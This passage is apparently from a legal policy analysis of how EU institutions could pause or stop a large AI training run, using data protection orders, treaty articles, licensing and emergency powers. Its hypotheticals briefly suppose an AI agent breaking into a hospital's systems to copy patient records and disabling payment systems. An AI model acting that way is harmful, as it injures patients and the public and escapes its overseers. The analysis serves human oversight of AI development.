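A supporter of data orders could reply that removing posts from the dataset on day 60 does not remove them from the checkpoint. According to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a model. If the order also covered the checkpoint, the developer would have to return to a version saved before it trained on the posts.

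How much this costs depends on when the developer used the data in training. Developers usually mix their sources, so the posts could have influenced the model from the first day. The developer would then have to start again on day 60, losing about €250 million in computing and finishing on day 160 at the earliest. But if it had added the posts only on day 90 and received the order on day 95, it could return to the day-90 checkpoint and lose five days and €21 million. A developer that expects legal trouble over a particular source can therefore limit its losses by using that source last.

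Such an order has some legal basis. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that some models contain personal data, and that if a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the erasure of the dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. On this view, continuing to train a checkpoint that contains personal data is itself processing, and the authority can ban it. However, the Hamburg authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data.

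In practice, regulators and courts have asked for less. X kept its models. HmbBfDI told Meta's users that an objection would affect only future training. The Cologne court knew that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. But it was reassured by Meta's promise to leave such data out of later training, so that the information would fade.

The Munich court, LG München I, went furthest by refusing OpenAI's request for at least six months to comply. OpenAI had argued that a model cannot unlearn a particular text and that training a new one would take that long. The court found that OpenAI could have trained a new model since GEMA's formal warning on 6 November 2024. A court may therefore accept that its order makes retraining necessary.

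But OpenAI could buy a licence, as the court noted, and avoid retraining. The judgment came 370 days after the warning, and by then OpenAI's next model was already on the market. An interim injunction would be quicker, but a court would hesitate to make a developer discard €250 million of computing over nine songs before a full trial.

Even a successful order would only delay the model. If the developer restarted on day 60, it would use 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total instead of 3 × 10^26, and the second version could be as dangerous as the first. The delay could still help an official who needs two months to prepare another measure.

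### Using a privacy power to prevent a catastrophe

A data protection authority can impose a ban quickly, but it may use that power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. The GDPR's purposes are to protect people with regard to their personal data and to allow such data to move freely. If an authority learned that the day-60 checkpoint could design a biological weapon, and banned the use of some badly documented personal data in the hope of stopping the run, the order could be challenged as a misuse of powers.

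The Court of Justice finds a misuse of powers when an institution uses a power exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the one it was given for. A developer would challenge a national authority's order in a national court, but German and French law have similar rules. The developer would look for evidence of the real motive, such as emails about biological weapons or the authority's indifference to the same data practices at other companies. Even without such evidence, the order would have to be proportionate to the privacy breach, so the authority could not use the danger of a biological weapon to justify a wider ban.

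The Cologne court made a similar distinction. It considered only how the training would affect the people whose data Meta would use. It left out harm from the AI's later operation, such as disinformation, because that harm was not yet sufficiently foreseeable and people could take action against it separately.

A government cannot solve this problem by instructing the authority either, since Article 52 of the GDPR forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anyone. The government can pass on evidence of a privacy breach, and its motive does not make the authority's order unlawful. If the authority would have issued the same order for privacy reasons alone, the order should survive a legal challenge, even if security officials welcome the delay to training.

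Data protection and public safety concerns sometimes overlap. If an agent built on a checkpoint from the training run broke into a hospital's computer systems and copied patient records, the data protection authority could ban similar tests until the developer had made them secure, and could order the developer to erase the records. To stop the rest of the run, the authority would still have to show that the training itself involved unlawful processing of personal data. Otherwise, the case would belong to the police or another authority responsible for public safety.

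## Passing an EU law that could stop training

No existing EU law was designed to stop a training run, but the EU legislature could pass such a law if a treaty article provides a legal basis for it. Four articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) might do so.

| Article | Vote | Speed in recent cases | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 (internal market) | Qualified majority in the Council, plus Parliament | 78 to 250 days | The law does too little for trade or competition |
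| 122 (economic emergencies) | Qualified majority in the Council | 9 to 69 days | The danger is not economic |
| 215 (sanctions) | Unanimity on the foreign policy decision, then a qualified majority | Days, once governments agree | The measure has no real foreign policy purpose |
| 352 (missing powers) | Unanimity in the Council, plus Parliament's consent | About 22 months | The law extends the EU's competences |

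### The test under Article 114

Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. It is the AI Act's main legal basis, and the Commission used it again in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus.

The leading case on the article's limits is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called *Tobacco Advertising*. The Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. It held that the article gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law must genuinely aim to improve how the market works, and it must also help to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Differences between national laws are not enough on their own. The EU can act against future obstacles only if they are likely and the law is designed to prevent them.

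The Court accepted that the EU could have banned tobacco advertising in newspapers and magazines, because these cross borders and more and more states were likely to restrict such advertising. But banning advertisements on ashtrays, parasols and cinema screens did nothing to help trade in those things. The directive also let states impose stricter rules and did not guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely.

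Lawmakers have learned from this case law which justifications to put in a law's recitals, which is why the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has called it a "drafting guide". Several strict laws have since survived legal challenges.

One example is the EU's ban on selling tobacco for oral use. In *Arnold André* (2004), the Court of Justice noted that two Member States had already banned these products and a third had adopted a ban when the EU first acted. The EU could replace these differing national rules with a ban of its own. It did not have to wait for scientists to agree on whether the products caused mouth cancer, and it could stop a harmful new product from becoming established in the market.

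The Court went further in *The Queen v. Secretary of State for Health* (2002), a case brought by British American Tobacco and other manufacturers. A directive prohibited the manufacture of cigarettes above certain tar and nicotine limits, even for export. The Court conceded that this ban did not directly improve the internal market, but upheld it because the cigarettes might be smuggled back into the EU, and a law under Article 114 may include measures that prevent people from circumventing its other prohibitions. The Court accepted this reasoning even though nobody could say precisely how large the smuggling trade was.

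The Czech Republic later challenged a directive that banned more types of semi-automatic firearms, arguing that the directive's real purpose was to fight crime and terrorism. In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the Court held that security can be a decisive reason for a law under Article 114 if the law also meets the internal market conditions. Since the directive amended an older one on firearms, the Court judged the two together. The EU may adapt an existing law to new dangers without having to justify each amendment on its own.

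### Applying the test to large training runs

A ban on all training runs above a certain size would resemble the tobacco advertising ban, because it would cover models for sale and also university experiments that nobody outside the laboratory would use. A university could argue that banning its model, like banning advertising on ashtrays, does not help anyone to trade.

A licence is easier to defend. If Germany required a 14-day pause for outside testing during each large run and the Netherlands did not, the pause would cost the developer in the example about €59 million in Germany, or 14 per cent of its computing costs. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court contrasted differences in production costs, which had justified EU rules on waste from titanium dioxide factories, with the remote advantages of advertising agencies. The waste rules governed how a factory worked, so Article 114 can cover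 production as well as sale.

The legal case for an EU law is weakest on evidence that national laws will diverge. The oral tobacco ban followed national bans, and in the cigarette case several states were considering their own limits. If no Member State is preparing a law on training, the Commission would be relying on the sort of abstract risk that the Court rejected in 2000. A serious bill in one or two national parliaments would therefore make an EU law much easier to defend in court.

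The legislature could also prohibit the sale of models that lack certain safeguards, then prohibit training them in the EU to stop developers from circumventing the sales ban. The manufacturing ban on cigarettes is a close precedent. Model weights are easier to copy than cigarettes are to smuggle, and a thief could then put the model into circulation. The developer would argue that good security is a less restrictive remedy than a ban. The Court rejected a similar argument about border controls in 2002, but it had evidence of a thriving illegal market in cigarettes.

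The firearms judgment favours amending the AI Act over passing a separate law, and the incidents of 2026 would count as changed circumstances. However, a developer could object that the two cases differ. The original firearms directive already regulated possession, and the amendment moved some weapons into a category that was already prohibited. The AI Act expressly does not regulate development, so a power to stop training would be a new kind of rule within it.

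If the law passes the internal market test, proportionality should be easier to satisfy than it is for a Commission order. The Court annuls legislation as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In the firearms case, the Court even accepted the lack of a formal impact assessment, because the institutions had other studies and consultations. But the institutions must be able to show the facts they relied on. For a training law, those would include evaluations of checkpoints, incident reports and an estimate of the burden a pause would impose.

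Article 114 can support orders in individual cases as well as general rules. After the financial crisis, the EU gave its securities regulator, ESMA, an emergency power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed securities hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Advocate General Jääskinen thought this power went beyond harmonisation (Court of Justice, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013), but the Court disagreed. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), stresses that conditions and criteria limit ESMA's discretion. ESMA must find a threat to financial markets or stability that has cross-border implications and that national authorities have not adequately addressed, and its measures lapse after three months unless it renews them. The law firm CMS, in *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014), called the outcome unexpected.

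The legislature could give the power to Member States instead. Article 114(10) provides for safeguard clauses, which let states take provisional measures for reasons such as public security or the protection of life, subject to EU control. Such a clause would let a national authority stop a run immediately and leave the Commission to review the decision. It would also end the dispute over whether the AI Act already prevents states from acting.

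How quickly the EU passes a law depends mostly on politics. The Digital Omnibus took 250 days, but a 2023 regulation to increase ammunition production, based partly on Article 114, took 78. In March 2020, Parliament and the Council used the same procedure to adopt an early Covid-19 funding law in 17 days. If they acted as quickly on a law proposed on day 60 of the example run, they would adopt it on day 77. The law could apply to the rest of the run, since the EU's general rule against retroactive legislation allows new rules to govern the future effects of an existing situation.

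### EU laws that already regulate research

EU law already requires some researchers to obtain permission before they start, whether or not they intend to sell anything.

| Law | Legal basis | Before the work starts | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2010/63/EU on animal experiments | Article 114 | A national authority must authorise the establishment and the project | Suspend or withdraw the establishment's authorisation, or withdraw the project's |
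| Directive 2009/41/EC on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms | Environmental policy, now Article 192 | The user notifies the authority, which must consent in writing to the riskiest work | Order the user to change, suspend or end the work |
| Euratom safeguards | Euratom Treaty, Articles 77 to 85 | The operator declares the installation's technical characteristics to the Commission | Put the company under administration for up to four months, or withdraw its nuclear material |

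#### Animal experiments

The directive on animal experiments is the best precedent for the legal basis. According to its first recital, differences between national rules could create barriers to trade in products whose development involves animal testing. Yet the directive also covers basic research, which may never lead to a product. A law on training could use the same reasoning, with AI models as the products. The precedent is less secure than the tobacco cases, because the Court does not seem to have ruled on whether Article 114 supports the directive's rules on basic research.

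The authorisation procedure would also suit a training run. The authority weighs a project's expected benefits against the harm to the animals. It normally has 40 working days to decide, and can take 15 more if the project is complex. Each year, inspectors must visit at least a third of the establishments that use animals, and some visits must be unannounced.

#### Genetically modified micro-organisms

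The directive on micro-organisms sorts contained work, such as laboratory research, into four classes by risk. Work in the lowest class needs no further notification once the user has notified the authority of the premises. For the second class, a laboratory new to such work can start 45 days after notifying the authority, unless the authority objects. Work in the two highest classes cannot start without the authority's written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if the premises are already approved for such work and 90 days if they are not.

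If new information significantly changes the risk, the authority can suspend or end work it has already approved, without having to prove that the laboratory broke a rule. An official would need a power close to this on day 60 of the example run, when a checkpoint turns out to be more dangerous than the developer predicted.

The environmental legal basis for rules on modified microbes would be harder to use for AI. EU environmental policy includes protecting human health, but a modified microbe endangers health by escaping and infecting people or other organisms. A model that helps someone attack a bank harms people in a way that has little to do with the environment. An environmental law could regulate a data centre's water and electricity use, but a court would recognise that an electricity limit applied only to dangerous models was not really meant to protect the environment.

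#### Nuclear material

Euratom is a separate community with its own treaty but shares the EU's institutions. Its safeguards ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If a company refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

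In 1990 the Commission used one of its strongest sanctions when it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German nuclear fuel manufacturer, under administration for four months. The Court upheld the decision in 1993. Under Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty, a state that hosts a "particularly dangerous" nuclear experiment must first obtain the Commission's opinion on additional safety measures, and needs the Commission's assent if the effects could reach another Member State.

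None of these powers can extend to AI chips by analogy, because Euratom's competence is limited to nuclear energy. Adding computing to the treaty would require every Member State to ratify an amendment. But the methods would work well for frontier training, which, like the production of nuclear fuel, depends on scarce equipment in large buildings that inspectors can find. The comparison no longer holds once training has produced a checkpoint, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot tell from a developer's records how many copies of a file exist.

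### Emergency measures under Article 122

Article 122(1) allows the Council to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission. Parliament has no vote. By 2010 the Council had adopted 137 acts under an early version of this article (Mańko, 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*). It has since used the article to respond to the pandemic and the energy crisis. One of the energy regulations capped the revenues of electricity producers, so the Council can use the article to impose duties on private companies.

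The Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) in December 2025, nine days after the Commission proposed it. The regulation keeps the Russian central bank's assets frozen. Slovakia and Hungary voted against it, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). Under the sanctions rules, either could have blocked the six-monthly renewal of the freeze. If the Commission proposed a measure against the example run on day 60 and the Council adopted it as quickly, the measure would take effect on day 69, with 31 per cent of the computation left.

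Another advantage of Article 122 is that the development exclusion would not block a measure adopted under it. Mańko explains that such measures have the same legal rank as ordinary legislation and do not have to conform to it.

The main difficulty is whether stopping a training run would count as an economic measure. The Council's lawyers consider that measures under Article 122(1) must be economic, respond to urgent difficulties and be temporary. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, took the broader view that they can also be non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. If an AI agent had disabled payment systems in several countries, a three-month suspension of similar training runs would have a good chance of meeting either standard. If evaluators had only reported on day 56 that a checkpoint could do this, the Council would be responding to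 a security risk that had not yet affected the economy.

Two court cases test how broadly the Council can use Article 122 TFEU. In one, T-150/26, the Russian central bank has challenged the asset freeze (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy and exceeds the EU's competence. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) calls the freeze a legal workaround and notes that it could last indefinitely.

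Parliament brought the other case, C-560/25, against SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans that the Council adopted 69 days after the Commission proposed it. The Council received the application on 28 August 2025, according to its *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, Parliament objected to the legal basis but asked the Court to keep the programme running until the EU replaced it. In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze expects the Court to uphold the programme. Such a ruling would help the Council's lawyers, but lending governments money for defence is much closer to economic policy than ordering a company to stop research.

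The Council could also create a legal framework before an emergency occurs. In 2022 it used Article 122 to create a permanent framework for medical supplies, with powers it can activate only during a health emergency. A similar framework for AI could include a power to order training stopped, usable only after the Council declares an emergency. This would save drafting time, although some scholars think permanent mechanisms go beyond the article's purpose.

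### Sanctions and the unanimity clause

Under Article 215, the EU can cut economic relations with a country or impose sanctions on individuals and companies. The Council must first adopt a foreign policy decision, normally unanimously, so one government can block it. Once the governments agree, the measures can follow within days, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The EU can use sanctions to restrict computing services directly, as it did in October 2025 when it restricted the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. If a hostile government secretly rented the data centre in the example, the Council could forbid the owner to serve that customer, and the run would end. The export rules on technical assistance might also stop the run, but only in much narrower circumstances.

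Sanctions against an ordinary developer in Frankfurt would probably fail in court. They must serve the EU's foreign and security policy, and a domestic company's safety practices are not foreign policy. The EU would also need evidence about the particular company. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court annulled the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets partly because the EU had not told him the case against him.

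Article 352 allows the Council to act where the treaties set an objective but do not provide the power to achieve it. The Council must be unanimous and the European Parliament must consent. The German government can vote in favour only after the German parliament has passed a law authorising it.

Jääskinen thought that Article 352 would have been the right basis for ESMA's emergency power, and a stop power for AI might fit it for the same reason. But the EU cannot use the article to pursue foreign policy aims, to bypass a treaty rule that excludes harmonisation or, as the Court held in *Opinion 2/94* (1996), to widen its own competences. The process is also slow. A modest change to the mandate of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency took from June 2020 to April 2022. Article 352 could be a useful second choice if the Court rejected Article 114, provided the law was prepared well before any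 emergency.

### Who could bind the EU to an international halt

Either the EU or its Member States might have the power to conclude an international agreement to halt training. Under the *ERTA* judgment of 1971 and Article 3(2) TFEU, only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect common EU rules. An agreement on which AI models companies may sell would affect the AI Act, so the EU would have to conclude it. It is less clear who may conclude an agreement on training, because the Act does not cover development. Both the EU and the Member States could claim competence over such an agreement, though the Member States would keep competence over training military AI.

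The most likely form is therefore a mixed agreement, which the EU and its Member States all sign. Under Article 218, the Council authorises the negotiations and later concludes the agreement for the EU, usually by qualified majority. Parliament must consent if it shares legislative power in the field the agreement covers. If the agreement were mainly about foreign and security policy, the Council would have to act unanimously but would not need Parliament's consent. If competence is in doubt, a Member State, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court for an opinion before the EU concludes the agreement.

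Ratification by every Member State can take many years. The EU and Canada signed their trade agreement in 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since September 2017, but several national parliaments had not ratified it eight years later. Provisional application could quickly bring the EU's part of a halt into effect, but the parts within national competence would depend on each state.

A Member State could not always act alone before the EU did. Sweden proposed adding a chemical to an international convention before the EU had agreed on a position, and in 2010 the Court ruled that Sweden had breached its duty of cooperation. France could face the same objection if it made an agreement with the United States to limit civilian training while the EU was already negotiating one.

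The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how much such an agreement can leave out. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is not part of the EU. The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, without separate signatures from its Member States. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A halt agreement with the same exclusions would not cover variant C, the model for a defence ministry, and would hardly apply to training in the other variants.

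An international agreement binds the EU's institutions and the Member States, so signing one would not let the EU give orders to a developer. The EU would normally need a law to impose duties on companies, and that law would need its own legal basis. The firearms directive is again a precedent, because the EU amended it under the internal market article to carry out a United Nations protocol on illicit firearms. The EU signed the protocol in January 2002 and passed the amendment in May 2008.

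### The minimum content of a stop power

No Commission proposal published in 2025 or 2026 appears to contain a power to stop training. The closest official step is the Commission's promise, in its Digital Omnibus proposal, to issue guidance on the AI Act's research exclusions, with medical research as the main example. Guidance can explain Article 2(8) of the Act but cannot amend it.

A workable law would first have to amend that article. It would also have to impose duties on anyone who *trains* a large model, whether or not they count as a provider. A regulation would be the best form because it applies directly, whereas states usually get about two years to turn a directive into national law. To satisfy *Tobacco Advertising*, the law should guarantee that a model trained under a licence can be sold throughout the EU if it meets the other rules.

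**Threshold.** The law might require a licence for runs above 10^26 FLOP. It should count all the computation that has gone into a model; otherwise a developer could avoid the licence by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. Better algorithms will let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, so the Commission should be able to lower the figure, as it already can for the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The law should also cover a smaller run if tests of a checkpoint reveal a specified dangerous ability.

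**Notice before the run.** Following the rules on micro-organisms, the law could require a developer to notify the Commission 90 days before its first large run and 45 days before later ones. Securing 90,000 chips takes far longer than that, so the notice period would rarely delay a run. The data centre's owner should have to notify the Commission as well. At the speeds assumed for the example run, a customer needs about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and an owner would almost certainly notice an order of that size.

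The Commission should be able to issue an interim order pausing a training run on evidence of a serious danger, without first proving a breach. The order could last 14 days and be renewable for up to three months, after which the Commission would have to adopt a final decision or let the run resume. It must cover the checkpoint as well as the computation, and forbid the developer to copy or move the checkpoint. Daily penalties would give the order some force, which a request under Article 93 lacks while a run is under way.

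**Authority over the data centre.** The Commission has no police, so EU competition law requires Member States to help its inspectors when a company resists, with police officers if necessary. A training law could impose the same duty and allow national officials to disconnect the computers. It should also protect the data centre's owner from contractual claims by the customer, because the risk of such claims would give the owner's lawyers a reason to delay.

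**Court review.** A developer could challenge the order in the General Court and ask for its suspension, as it can with other Commission decisions. But an urgent order needs an earlier check. The law could require a national judge's approval before officials enter the building, or within three days if they cannot wait. It should also provide for compensation if the Commission had no reasonable basis for the order, which would make a court more likely to accept such a drastic power.

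### The four variants under such a law

The new power would work best in variant A, where the developer trains in the EU for the EU market. The Commission would know about the run three months before it started and could attach conditions to the licence, such as tests of certain checkpoints. If evaluators reported a serious risk on day 56, the Commission could order a pause the next day. Under the current rules, no request would come before day 70, even on an optimistic timetable.

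The same order could stop variant B, where the developer keeps the model for its own use, but the order would face a more serious legal challenge. The developer would argue that a model nobody sells has no connection to the internal market. The Commission could reply that someone might steal and release the model, that the developer would use it to make products for sale, and that the directive on animal experiments also covers research that is not meant to lead to a product. Because it is hard to predict which side would win, the legislature should put runs for internal use in a separate article. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court annulled the whole directive because saving the lawful parts would have meant rewriting it. With a separate article, the Court could annul the rule on internal use and leave the rest in force.

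Variant C would remain outside the law as long as the model was exclusively for defence. Euratom's safeguards have a similar exception for nuclear material being processed for military purposes. The law could still require the ministry to certify that the run is for defence, so that a contractor could not avoid a licence by calling its project military. If the contractor later wanted to sell the model to hospitals, it would need a licence before any further training for that purpose.

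In variant D, the American run, the Commission could not send anyone to turn off the computers. But the law could bar models trained without equivalent safeguards from the EU market. The EU already bans the sale of cosmetics whose makers relied on new animal tests to prove their safety, and in 2016 the Court held that it does not matter where the tests took place. If losing that market did not deter the developer, the EU would need US cooperation to stop the run, through an agreement or an American order.
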